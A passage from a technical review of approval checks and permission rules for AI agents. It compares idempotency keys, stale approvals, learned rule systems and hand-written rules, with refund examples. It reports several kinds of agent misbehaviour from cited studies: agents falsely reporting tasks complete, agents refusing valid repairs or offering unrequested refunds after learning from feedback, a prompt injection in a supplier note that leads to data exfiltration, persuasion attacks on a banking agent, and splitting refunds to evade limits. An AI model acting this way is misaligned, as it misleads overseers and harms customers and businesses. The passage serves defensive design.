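A check that consults the payment records can still allow a second refund, because a refund in progress may not appear in them yet. When a request times out, the agent can't tell whether the payment failed, went through without a reply or is still in progress. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 simulated episodes with timeouts and other faults but no approval check. When the original action had succeeded and was in the records, leading models told to act exactly once created a duplicate in only 0.5% of episodes. The rate rose to 56% when the action was still in progress and not yet in the records.

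A check that used the same records would make the same mistake. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries, so that the service performs the action only once. Making these keys available for every action that changes something reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it when they retried.

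It would therefore be safer for the shop's software to derive the key from the order and the complaint than to let the agent choose it. This also helps because an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the request or switching tools, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. The shop can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate, since in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, Li's agents reported that they had completed the task.

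Two actions checked at the same moment can also each pass but together exceed a limit. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a budget of 10 credits with 9 already spent. Two operations each need one credit, and both are checked before either spends it. Each check is correct when it is made, but spending reaches 11. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking the remaining limit and reserving part of it in a single indivisible step, so that a credit reserved for one operation is no longer available to the other.

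### Approvals that rest on old facts

Software can check for a change of policy as it does for a change of tool, by comparing the version stored with each approved example to the current one. It has to do this just before an action such as a payment, because an approval can lapse after an earlier check. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories about three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example because a script was rewritten or a policy became stricter.

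Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making a change confirm, as part of the same operation, that the change has a complete and current justification. All parts of that justification must come from a single approval. Suppose someone approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone approves a change to that version but then withdraws the approval. A check that looks separately for a live approval and for an approval naming version 8 would find both, even though the only live approval is for version 7.

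In tests with coding agents, a service that checked only the state of the files accepted all 12 changes to a live system after their approval had been withdrawn. A service with the full check accepted none of them. The full check typically takes less than a millisecond longer than a simpler one. Each approval in these tests covered one exact action, whereas an approved example covers every action that matches it, so an outdated example could let through many wrong payments.

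The delay between checking an action and running it is longest when the action waits for a person to approve it. *Stateful Governance* therefore calls for another check after the person approves, unless the system has reserved what the action needs.

Looking up every fact before every action takes time, and it isn't always worth it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, consider an agent that stored a shipping address sixty days ago. It can reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. Let p be the probability that the address is wrong, D the loss from shipping to a wrong address, K the cost of not shipping, and c the cost of a perfectly reliable lookup. The expected costs are:

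ship without a lookup: pD

don't ship: K

look up the address, and ship only if it is right: c + pK

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance p of a wrong address is 5%, the cost K of not shipping is 20 dollars, and the cost c of a lookup is 1 dollar. Looking up the address first then costs 2 dollars on average. Shipping without a lookup costs an average of only 50 cents for documents that cost 10 dollars to replace, so the agent should just ship them. For an item worth 1,000 dollars, the average is 50 dollars, so the agent should look up the address, or not ship if it can't. If the lookup is right only 90% of the time, the agent should skip it and not ship items worth more than 3,240 dollars, because even a favourable answer would leave too much doubt to justify the cost of the lookup.

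The researchers' system, AMV-Guard, estimates these quantities for the facts behind each action, then proceeds, looks something up or declines. They tested it in two simulated environments. The table shows how often a harmful action ran, and the paper's measure of coverage, which is the share of all cases in which an approved action ran:

| Policy | ToolSandbox: harmful | ToolSandbox: action ran | AppWorld: harmful | AppWorld: action ran |
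|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 100% | 18.95% | 100% |
| Look up everything first | 23.67% | 62.67% | 6.32% | 37.37% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 44.17% | 7.89% | 57.37% |

Coverage was low in ToolSandbox because only a third of the original proposals were safe, and AMV-Guard let all of those run. In AppWorld, where the researchers used a simplified version, it let only 70.53% of the safe proposals run, and the agents completed 28.0% of their tasks instead of 35.5%. The harm figures leave out errors in the agent's original plan. With those errors included, 7.03% of all ToolSandbox episodes still ended in harm.

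AMV-Guard checks remembered facts rather than remembered approvals, and it declines where the strict design would ask a person. But the same reasoning applies to approved examples, because they also depend on remembered facts. The shop could rely on a month-old record for a 40-dollar refund and look everything up again for a 4,000-dollar one.

### Acceptable steps that add up to a violation

An agent could replace a customer's registered card and then refund an order to the registered card. The library may well contain an approved example of each step. With 20 kinds of approved action, there are 8,000 possible sequences of three, and nobody will have reviewed most of them. An agent could also pay out 4,000 dollars by issuing a hundred refunds of 40 dollars each.

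*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then proposes to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

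The monitor records where every file came from. Any file the agent writes inherits the origins of all its source material, even if the agent used only part of that material. Before an action with outside effects, the monitor compares the combined result with the user's restrictions. It found 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its record of accumulated effects and 48 without the links between files. The 80 cases were variations on 16 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 80 independent cases would be.

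When the monitor could block actions, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52. It completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. The monitor compares actions with one user's instructions rather than with a library, but a library check could use the same record of origins. That record has to be complete, because the monitor found only 51 of the 80 violations when part of it was missing. The check would therefore also need a record of routine steps, such as reading and copying files, that never need approval themselves.

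## Turning approved cases into general rules

An approval covers one specific action, and every later action differs from it in some way. Even a refund with identical text goes to a different customer or happens at a different time. To reuse an approval, the check has to ignore some differences, and choosing which ones to ignore creates a general rule.

### The rule inside every match

Each approved example e stands for a whole set of actions:

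R(e) = every action that the check would match to e

Each way of matching gives this set a different shape. For one approved refund of 40 dollars, the implied rules are:

| Way of matching | Implied rule |
|---|---|
| Identical text, without the order number | Refund exactly 40 dollars on any order, at any time |
| Field by field, with 40 dollars as a maximum | Refund up to 40 dollars to the original card, on any order |
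| Similarity above a threshold | Run anything that the embedding model places close enough to this refund |
| A model judge | Run anything that the judge considers comparable |

Staff can read the first two rules and object to them. They can explore the similarity rule only by trying out actions, except in very simple cases such as the word-count embedding. With that embedding, anyone who sets the threshold to 0.80 allows every version of the approved text "refund 40 to original card" with one word replaced, including "refund 40 to stolen card", though nobody would write that rule down.

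A library of a thousand examples is a thousand rules joined by "or", so an action passes if it matches any one of them. It matters how broad each rule is, who decided how broad to make it, and whether anyone can read it.

### Keeping cases or generalizing them

Suppose the shop has approved refunds of 20, 35 and 60 dollars for damaged goods. If the library keeps these as separate cases and matches them strictly, a refund of 45 dollars may have to wait for a person to approve it. If software merges them into "refund up to 60 dollars for damaged goods", the new refund can run. The merged rule is also shorter and easier to review. But nobody approved the rule itself, and if the manager withdraws one of the three approvals, it isn't obvious how the rule should change.

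Approvals alone can't determine how broad a rule should be. The rules "up to 60 dollars", "up to 500 dollars" and "any refund" all permit the three approved refunds. Xu and Stoller compare their method for learning access rules from logs to programs that learn logical rules from positive examples only. Both allow a rule to cover more than the examples it was learned from. Something else, such as a refused action, a person's choice or a built-in preference for narrow rules, has to exclude the broadest rules. Cotrini Jimenez's program uses such a preference. Roughly, it keeps a rule only if enough requests support it, every sizeable part of it has support, and no shorter rule would do the same.

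A rule that extends too far is an overgeneralization. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of the risks from agents' memories, lists several from customer service. In one, an agent remembers giving full refunds for lost packages and extends them to packages that the customer signed for. In another, it remembers small refunds and treats them as a way to save money in every case, which invites abuse. Agents can also overgeneralize refusals. If an agent remembers that cheap gifts have no warranty, it may reject every request to repair a gift, even where regulations require the same warranty.

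Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured a similar effect with 40 hand-written cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave a model some past actions with the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured whatever had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. For example, a service agent can learn that refunds bring good ratings and start to offer them to customers who haven't asked. The figure isn't an error rate for a library of approved examples, because these memories recorded which actions had succeeded rather than which were allowed, and the agent used them to choose its actions, with no separate check. It is still a reason not to let a model generalize from outcomes without review.

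Researchers in access control usually treat learned rules as drafts. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) states that programs that learn rules are not meant to replace human administrators, especially when they learn from logs. When the logs contained only about 7% of all possible requests, the learned rules correctly authorized at least 40% of future requests, and 80% in some cases. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati add that most such policies deny a request that no rule covers, whereas the strict design would ask a person.

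### Letting the approver choose the width

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that asks the user how far each approval should extend. Many agent products offer only "allow once" and "always allow", and the second option covers every later use of the tool. ConLeash instead offers several scopes, so when an agent tries to read a file, the user can approve access to that file, its folder or a larger directory.

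To compare a new call with earlier approvals, ConLeash describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does to it (such as read, write or delete). An approval covers a new call only if the call stays within it on all four:

source within the approved source, and destination within the approved destination, and sensitivity within the approved sensitivity, and effects within the approved effects

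If permission to read one file is widened to its whole folder, it covers reading the other files there but not deleting them. A shop could offer similar options for the lamp refund, such as exactly 40 dollars, up to 50 dollars, or any amount up to the purchase price.

Li and colleagues also considered storing only the exact description of each approved call. They call this overfitting, because agents constantly vary details such as the names of temporary files. The list of approvals would grow without sparing the user many questions. In theory, software could search for the smallest set of rules that reproduces all the user's past decisions, but if the user had never refused anything, that would be a single rule that allows everything. ConLeash avoids this by leaving the choice to the user.

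ConLeash is also close to the strict design, because it normally sends a call outside every approval to the user. Unlike that design, it compares categories instead of similarity scores, lets users set prohibitions that no approval can override, and relies on a language model to put each call into the categories. The model took 4.69 seconds per call, while the comparison took 8.2 milliseconds.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash by replaying 50 work sessions from six developers. Using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, they found that 291 of the 1,435 tool calls went beyond an earlier approval. ConLeash caught 278 of these, and "always allow" caught none. This shows that ConLeash applies its definition reliably, but not that the developers would have drawn the same boundaries. In a separate study, 16 participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions when they could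 limit its scope, and in 13.3% when it covered the whole tool.

### How AgentGuardian learns rules from supervised runs

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) generalizes from approved examples without asking anyone about individual rules. Users run the agent on ordinary tasks during a trial period, called staging, while the system records the agent's tool calls. AgentGuardian assumes that nobody misuses the agent during this period, although staff can remove rare or odd inputs. Every remaining call serves as an approved example, even if nobody has looked at it.

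The system uses these records to build a graph of permitted tool sequences. It draws an arrow from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one run. If a research agent always listed a folder's files before reading one, it must do so in later runs too.

The system then converts each call into a list of 150 numbers. They represent the input, the agent's stated reasoning, the result and the type of tool, along with measurements such as the time of day and the duration. It groups calls with similar lists and writes a rule for each group. For measurements, the rule records the range of values in the group. For text, software looks for shared beginnings and endings and drafts a regular expression, which is a text pattern with wildcards. A language model then merges the drafts into a shorter set. The resulting test is:

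The call runs only if its place in the tool sequence is permitted and, for at least one group, its text fits that group's pattern and its measurements are within that group's ranges.

Embeddings thus help to write the rules but not to apply them. Staff can read the finished rules, which they can't do with a similarity threshold. When a call breaks a rule, AgentGuardian raises an alert or stops the agent, whereas the strict design would refer the call to a person.

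Ranges are a crude way to generalize. If the shop used the range of its three approved amounts, the rule would allow refunds from 20 to 60 dollars. It would stop a 5-dollar refund, which the manager would surely have approved, and allow a 60-dollar refund for a lamp that cost 15 dollars. A person who saw the three approvals would probably infer an upper limit and check it against the item's price.

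Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on a research assistant and an IT support agent. They wrote 100 ordinary inputs per agent, using 60 for staging and 40 for testing. They also tested each agent on 10 inputs that should cause a violation. AgentGuardian missed 2 of the 20 violations and refused 8 of the 80 ordinary runs, a rate of 10% in both cases. The test was small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 1% to 32% for missed violations and about 4% to 19% for wrong refusals.

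Six more ordinary runs failed because the agent's own model invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools. AgentGuardian usefully flagged all six, but including its eight wrong refusals, 14 of the 80 ordinary requests had problems. Four of the wrong refusals involved unusually long inputs or slow processing. The other four followed tool sequences that staging had not covered.

Some of the violations were easy to detect. The published examples include an email address with two @ signs and a request for research from the year 2028. A refund to a stranger's card has no such defect, and a text pattern that accepts one valid card number would probably accept another.

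The number of staging runs made a large difference. For a tool that writes files, the pattern learned from 10 inputs accepted practically any text, but the pattern from all 60 was much narrower. This is probably because a few unrelated inputs have little in common except that they are text, while a larger set contains groups with a recognizable structure. A program that generalizes from a small library may therefore permit almost everything, whereas the strict design permits very little and sends most actions to a person.

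More examples don't guarantee a good rule either. Abaev and colleagues publish a sample rule for reading files and explain that it limits the agent to text files in two folders, Cars and AI. In simplified form, the pattern accepts any of these paths:

- ./Cars/(anything).txt
- ./AI/ai-(anything)-2025.txt
- ./(anything).txt

The last alternative accepts a text file in any folder if its path contains no spaces, so the first two restrict nothing. Anyone who read the pattern closely could spot this, and an automatic test with a few forbidden paths would have caught it. Learned rules need such tests as much as library edits do.

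### How LiSA combines broad and local rules

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory to a language model that allows or refuses an agent's actions. Users report some of the model's mistakes, and LiSA turns these reports into rules in ordinary language without retraining the model. It uses refusals as well as approvals, which gives it evidence of where a rule should stop applying.

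At the end of each simulated day, a stronger model reads the new reports and writes up to three broad rules. One rule allows people in confidential jobs to share public information, such as an event's schedule. Software then merges rules with similar embeddings.

A broad rule can cover actions that need opposite verdicts. To find such rules, LiSA groups similar past cases and looks for groups that contain both allowed and refused actions. For each of these groups, it writes local rules listing the details that distinguish the allowed actions from the refused ones. One group concerned telling others about a lecture that a friend had attended. This tended to be acceptable when the lecture was public and unacceptable when it involved a fringe group with radical beliefs. In the shop, a local rule might separate damage reported within 30 days from damage reported later.

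Local rules are worth adding only where verdicts really are mixed. Let m be the share of all actions that a broad rule covers, and η the share of those that should be refused. If the broad rule gives all of them the verdict that suits the majority, dividing it into narrower rules can prevent errors on at most this share of all actions:

m × (the smaller of η and 1 − η)

Suppose a rule about damaged goods covers 10% of the agent's actions, and a fifth of those should be refused. Local rules can then correct at most 2% of all actions, and would correct none if every action under the rule had the same right answer.

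LiSA also holds back broad rules until they have a record of success. Suppose a rule has agreed with s reports and disagreed with c. The simple success rate, s/(s + c), is 100% after one success and also after twenty, although twenty are much better evidence. LiSA instead treats the rule's true accuracy as unknown and begins by assuming that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The reports change these probabilities into what statisticians call a Beta distribution:

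true accuracy ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

LiSA's confidence in the rule is the 5% quantile of this distribution, the value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. For a rule that has never failed, the probability that its accuracy is below x is x raised to the power s + 1. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

confidence = 0.05^(1/(s + 1))

| Successes without a failure | Confidence |
|---|---|
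| 1 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.87 |
| 298 | 0.99 |

The default threshold is 0.55, so a rule with no failures comes into use after five successes. A rule with one failure needs about seven successes. This threshold is reasonable for advice to a model but far too lenient for a rule that releases money by itself. A shop would need 298 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a rule is at least 99% accurate.

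The counts are also less strict than the formula suggests, because a new rule gets credit for every report in that day's batch whose correct verdict matches its own, whatever the report was about. If a day's batch contains six reports, all about actions the model wrongly refused, any new permissive rule starts with six successes and immediately passes the threshold.

When a new action arrives, LiSA retrieves up to two broad rules that have passed the confidence threshold and up to two local rules, which need no minimum confidence. The model uses these rules as evidence when it decides whether to allow the action, but the rules don't grant permission themselves. If LiSA finds no relevant rule, the base model decides alone, whereas the strict design would ask a person.

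### What wrong labels do to general rules

Kim and colleagues compared LiSA with other kinds of memory on three test sets about privacy and harmful requests. Each simulation lasted five or ten days, with 50 or 60 cases a day. After each day, every system received the correct verdicts only for the cases it had got wrong. In some runs, the researchers randomly flipped a share of these verdicts between "allow" and "refuse".

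Two of the alternatives represent the choice between cases and rules. *Synapse* (2023) describes a method that retrieves similar past tasks as examples for an agent that operates a computer. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes one that draws general strategies from an agent's successes and failures. Kim and colleagues adapted both, so their Synapse retrieves corrected verdicts on similar actions, and their ReasoningBank turns corrected mistakes into general written policies. The scores are F1, calculated separately for allowed and refused actions and then averaged, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the base model:

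| Memory | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Retrieved cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Generalized policies (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Generalized policies did clearly better than retrieved cases when the labels were correct, but slightly worse when a fifth of the labels were flipped. Flipping the labels removed two thirds of the policies' advantage over the model without memory, and a little over a third of the retrieved cases' advantage.

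A simple model shows why. Suppose a stored record affects k later actions, and the base model alone would get a share b of them wrong. Let ρ be the share of records with a flipped label. Assume that the model always follows the record, that a correct record gives the right verdict on all k actions, and that a flipped one gives the wrong verdict on all of them. A correct record then fixes bk mistakes, and a flipped one spoils (1 − b)k decisions that would have been right. The average gain is:

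(1 − ρ)bk − ρ(1 − b)k = k(b − ρ)

A general policy has a large k, so each correct label helps with many actions. But its scope includes many actions that the base model already handles well, so b is fairly low and flipped labels do a lot of damage. A retrieved case affects fewer actions, but they closely resemble a known mistake, so b is higher. Say that a policy affects 100 actions with b at 30%, and a case affects 10 actions with b at 60%. With correct labels the policy gains 30 correct decisions and the case 6. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the gains fall to 10 and 4. At 40%, the policy does more harm than good, while the case still helps a little. (These numbers are invented.)

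LiSA lost less than a third of its gain, largely because of the confidence threshold. With a fifth of the labels flipped, LiSA scored 0.917 with the threshold, 0.883 when it used the simple success rate instead, and 0.854 when it used every broad rule immediately. With correct labels, removing the threshold lowered the score only from 0.962 to 0.959, while removing the local rules lowered it to 0.931.

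Such a threshold handles random errors most easily, because later reports tend to contradict them. If a manager regularly approves refunds that the shop's policy forbids, each new approval looks like another success for the wrong rule. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real use may be systematic. A library of approved examples has the same weakness, and generalizing makes it worse, because a mistaken approval can then affect refunds that look nothing like the original.

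### Checking learned rules before they take effect

LiSA's rules are sentences that a model interprets, so two of them can contradict each other without anyone noticing until both apply to the same action. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with LiSA, learns formal rules that software applies exactly. A language model converts each action into a record with fixed fields, such as recipient, data sensitivity and authorization, and each field takes its value from a fixed list. A rule combines conditions on these fields with a verdict. For example, a rule might refuse an action if the data is confidential and the recipient is outside the organization.

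After each batch of feedback, a model proposes up to 30 sets of changes, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. Ordinary software, called the verifier, rejects any set that contains an invalid rule or a conflict. Two rules conflict if they have opposite verdicts and some possible record matches both. "Allow refunds for damaged goods" conflicts with "refuse refunds to a card not used for the order", because a refund for damaged goods could go to another card. The model could resolve this by limiting the first rule to the original card. Since every field has a fixed list of values, the verifier can find such conflicts before a real action matches both rules.

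VEPA then replays past cases with each remaining set of rules. One score measures how well the rules repair earlier mistakes, and another measures how well they preserve earlier correct decisions. VEPA ranks the sets by the lower of their two scores and chooses the top one, so a set that scores 0.8 on both beats one that scores 0.9 for repairs and 0.7 for preservation. VEPA can therefore accept rules that reverse some correct decisions. For payments, a shop should also require that no correctly refused case becomes an allowed one.

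An accepted rule has no effect until enough labelled cases support it. VEPA uses the same Beta distribution as LiSA but applies it to the rule's error rate, and it activates the rule once the median falls to 5% or below. That takes 13 supporting cases if no case contradicts the rule, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do. The test uses the median, so a rule that has only just qualified has a nearly 50% chance of a true error rate above 5%. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 5%, VEPA would need 58 supporting cases and no contradictions. VEPA also counts the cases that led to a rule as support for it, which, as Nguyen and colleagues note, makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Counting only later cases would be safer, but rules would take longer to activate.

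In the tests, VEPA started without rules and received correct verdicts for half of the cases in each batch. By the last batch, its active rules covered about 80% to 89% of new actions, depending on the test set. On a mixture of three test sets, its F1 on the actions it covered was about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for LiSA on the same actions. With 10% of the labels flipped, the scores were about 0.81 and 0.76. VEPA's updates turned 3.8% of previously correct decisions into errors, compared with 8.5% for LiSA. Removing the verifier had the largest effect, lowering F1 over all actions by 0.13, while activating every accepted rule immediately lowered it by only 0.03.

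In VEPA, a language model judges the actions that no active rule covers. If a person judged them instead, VEPA would be much closer to the strict design, although it would still learn refusals as well as permissions. Either way, its accuracy is too low for payments. The model can also make errors when it fills in the record, before the rules apply. And VEPA can't learn a rule about a fact that none of the record's fixed fields covers, such as an earlier refund.

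## How the check compares with hand-written rules

Learned rules depend on which cases the software happened to see. The shop could write its own instead. A hand-written rule is a condition that a person writes and software applies exactly, such as "refund at most 100 dollars". The closest counterpart to the strict design is a set of rules that grant permission:

Run a only if it meets every condition of at least one rule. Otherwise, ask a person.

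Both designs hold any action that no rule or approved example covers. They differ in how people tell the software what they permit, either by writing rules that describe the limits or by giving examples of allowed actions.

### A spending limit and a goodwill gesture

A limit of 100 dollars takes one line of code, which allows 100.00 and holds 100.01. Examples convey the same limit badly. Suppose a two-sided library contains an approved refund of 95 dollars and a refused one of 110, and the check gives each new refund the verdict of the closest amount. If p is the highest approved amount and r the lowest refused one, refunds run up to:

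(p + r) / 2

That is 102.50 dollars here, so a refund of 101 would run. The shop's real limit lies somewhere between p and r, so the error is at most (r − p)/2, or 7.50 dollars. To get the error below a cent, staff would have to approve a refund of 100.00 and refuse one of 100.01, which amounts to writing the rule as two records. The strict design is even less accurate, because it stores no refusals and a changed amount may barely affect the similarity score.

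Suppose the shop also wants the agent to offer "a reasonable goodwill gesture" when something goes wrong. A rule might allow a credit of up to 10 dollars for any parcel at least three days late. That rule would approve a credit for a box of screws that came three days late, but hold one for a present that came one day late and missed the birthday. The shop could add a condition for presents, but it might then need others for weddings, holidays and regular customers. A manager could probably decide twenty such cases in less time than it would take to define "reasonable".

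Examples make such a standard easier to express, but not necessarily easier for software to apply to later cases. A similarity search may place the screws close to the birthday present because both records describe a late parcel.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar requirement in a test policy for airline agents, which must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. They suggest replacing it with an exact rule that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can enforce that rule, but it would also deny compensation to a customer who asked for "something for the trouble".

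| | Hand-written rules | Library of approved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Exact if the facts are in fixed fields | Approximate, unless the check also compares fields |
| Unforeseen cases | A person decides, unless a broad rule happens to cover them | A person decides, unless they resemble an approved action |
| Work for staff | Defining boundaries | Judging many cases |
| Reason for a hold | The condition that failed | The closest example and its score |
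| Speed | Typically milliseconds | Slightly slower, because of the embedding and the search |
| Change of policy | Edit a condition | Find and withdraw every affected example |

### How much of a policy fits into exact rules

Hong and colleagues measured how much of a policy software can enforce exactly. They used the policies for three test agents, one for airline bookings, one for a car's voice assistant and one for medical records, and excluded sentences that only gave information or that no agent could fulfil. Software could enforce 93 of the remaining 126 requirements (74%): 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records.

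For 88 of these 93, a simple check was enough, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. For the other five, software had to track the order of steps or the flow of data. The requirements that software could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, and judgments such as whether a customer had explicitly asked for something. A library of approved actions wouldn't correct the agent's tone or stop it from inventing facts in a reply, so examples could cover only some of these requirements.

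The airline and car policies come from benchmarks, and language models wrote the medical one, so none of these is the policy of a working business. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 68 contained no requirement precise enough to check. Some gave only goals, such as refusing anything unsafe, which nobody can turn into an exact rule. Examples don't necessarily solve this problem. In one benchmark, the correct response is to refuse to say whether a sales lead is qualified but to answer a nearly identical question, so a library built from its labels would contain contradictory examples.

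The researchers then ran the agents with and without exact checks:

| Agent | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, no run broke an enforceable rule, because the software rejects every call that would break one. Without the checks, the medical agent broke a rule in 62% of 50 runs in which simulated users tried to make it do so. The rate was 78% when the agent wrote its own web requests instead of using dedicated tools.

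The gains in completed tasks are less certain. They are statistically significant for the car and medical agents in the table, but not for the airline agent, which completed six more tasks out of 50 with GPT-4o and one more with GPT-5. Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks help because the error message names the requirement that was broken, so the agent can try something else.

Stronger models break fewer rules, but such checks aren't redundant, because leading models still failed in Zhao and Lin's office tasks.

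Writing the rules also takes expertise. The researchers left out ten of the 34 enforceable medical requirements because they lacked medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The errors that Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found in hand-written prohibitions also suggest that rules are hard to write correctly. A doctor might find it easier to approve a hundred prescriptions than to write limits for every drug, but only exact limits would reliably stop a dose in the wrong unit.

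Nguyen, in *VerAct*, makes a similar case for exact checks. VerAct lets a language model propose actions and uses symbolic verification to check whether they are safe under a set of logical conditions. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, it completed 80.1% of tasks and violated no constraint, whereas guardrails that relied on generated code achieved 15.4%. When language models verified their own actions instead, performance fell by 41%, mainly because of confusion about time and arithmetic errors. Ordinary software handles dates and arithmetic well, and a refund policy needs both, for example to enforce a 30-day limit or a maximum total. As with Hong and colleagues' checks, the finding of no violations applies only to the constraints that someone had encoded.

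### Speed, reasons and changes of policy

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes and tests the Open Agent Passport, an open specification for exact rules on tool calls. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the software, so the test results come from a vendor. The specification's sample refund rule denies a refund if the amount exceeds the agent's limit, the currency isn't supported or the stated reason isn't on a list. Each denial includes a code for the condition that failed.

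In 1,000 requests to APort's cloud service, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, not counting the time to reach the service over the network. Evaluating the rules took about 15 milliseconds. Looking up the agent's permissions and signing a record of the decision took most of the rest. The median was higher on a local machine, at 174 milliseconds, because a separate Python process had to start.

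Like hand-written rules, a similarity check against a few thousand examples usually takes well under a second, so speed matters little in choosing between them. Both are much faster than a person and usually faster than a model judge.

APort also invited the public to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. Under the most restrictive policy, none of 879 did, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize. In several sessions, people convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate, but the rules still blocked it. Exact rules have an advantage here because persuading the model does not change how they apply.

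But the comparison makes the rules look better than they are, because the restrictive policy would stop honest customers from making payments too. Uchibeke describes it as having "zero capabilities" and a limit of 0 dollars. The result is weak evidence of how well rules separate good transfers from bad ones. The software also can't yet refer a case to a person, although the specification provides for it.

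Rules give better reasons for a hold than a library does. If a refund fails because it exceeds 100 dollars, the agent can propose a smaller one or tell the customer about the limit. A library can report only that the closest example scored, say, 0.87, which is of little use to the agent or the customer. When the library allows an action, the matching record at least shows who approved a similar one, when and for what purpose, but an auditor who asks why the two actions counted as similar won't find the answer in the score.

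Precise reasons also make a rule easier to get around. An agent that learns the limit could split a large refund into smaller ones. Uchibeke lists this as a weakness of the current version, which checks each call separately. A draft of the next version adds limits on totals over time.

With a hand-written rule, the shop can lower its refund limit from 100 dollars to 50 by changing one number, and every later refund follows the new limit. With a library, staff have to withdraw every approval between 50 and 100 dollars, and the check still allows refunds like any they miss. A library makes it easier to add a single exception, because a manager who wants to offer more for late wedding presents can approve one such credit without rewriting a general condition and working out what else it affects. Mistakes in a rule also tend to affect more refunds. Typing 1,000 instead of 100 affects every refund,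 while a careless approval affects only the refunds that the check matches to it.

### Where exact rules run out

Hand-written rules can do badly in situations their writers didn't anticipate. Yang's AgentTrust has 170 rules, which mostly flag dangerous patterns. They gave the right verdict on 95.4% of 630 actions of familiar kinds. On 189 unfamiliar actions, they were right only 48.1% of the time, missing 52.9% of the dangerous actions and flagging 22.4% of the safe ones.

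To see whether more rules would help, Yang wrote an additional set for cloud services and automated software builds, using separate development data. The table shows accuracy on six of the eight kinds of unfamiliar action, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model judge:

| Kind of action | Original rules | With added rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud permissions and secrets | 40% | 70% | 100% |
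| Network traffic | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Software builds | 36% | 48% | 96% |
| Databases | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| Monitoring | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Software packages | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| All eight kinds | 48% | 56% | 85% |

The added rules reduced the overall share of dangerous actions missed to 33.3%, but did not lower it for databases, monitoring or software packages. Yang argues that harmless and harmful actions in these categories look alike and differ only in intent. The table supports this less clearly than the paper claims, because it also lists network traffic and software builds as dependent on intent, and the share missed fell in both. The argument does hold when a harmless and a harmful command have identical text.

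Much of this failure comes from using rules to block actions rather than to permit them. Rules that permitted actions would have sent most of the unfamiliar attacks to a person, along with many harmless actions. Not all rules do this badly on new tasks. Agent-Sentry's rule-based version handled unfamiliar runs better than its statistical version did.

Copying the closest stored verdict was little better than guessing when acceptability depended on intent, so these results don't support the strict design either. Past cases helped when a model judge could read them as evidence. On the same 98 actions, the judge alone was right 70% of the time. Adding past verdicts from a single model raised this only to 72%, but keeping just those on which two models agreed raised it to 84%. Past verdicts known to be correct should have worked at least as well as the agreed ones, but they gave 79%, so differences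 of five points in a sample this small probably mean little.

The choice between rules and examples resembles the one in law between statutes and precedents. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared detailed written safety rules with brief principles and illustrative cases. They studied chat models that decide whether to answer a request, not checks that permit or block an agent's actions.

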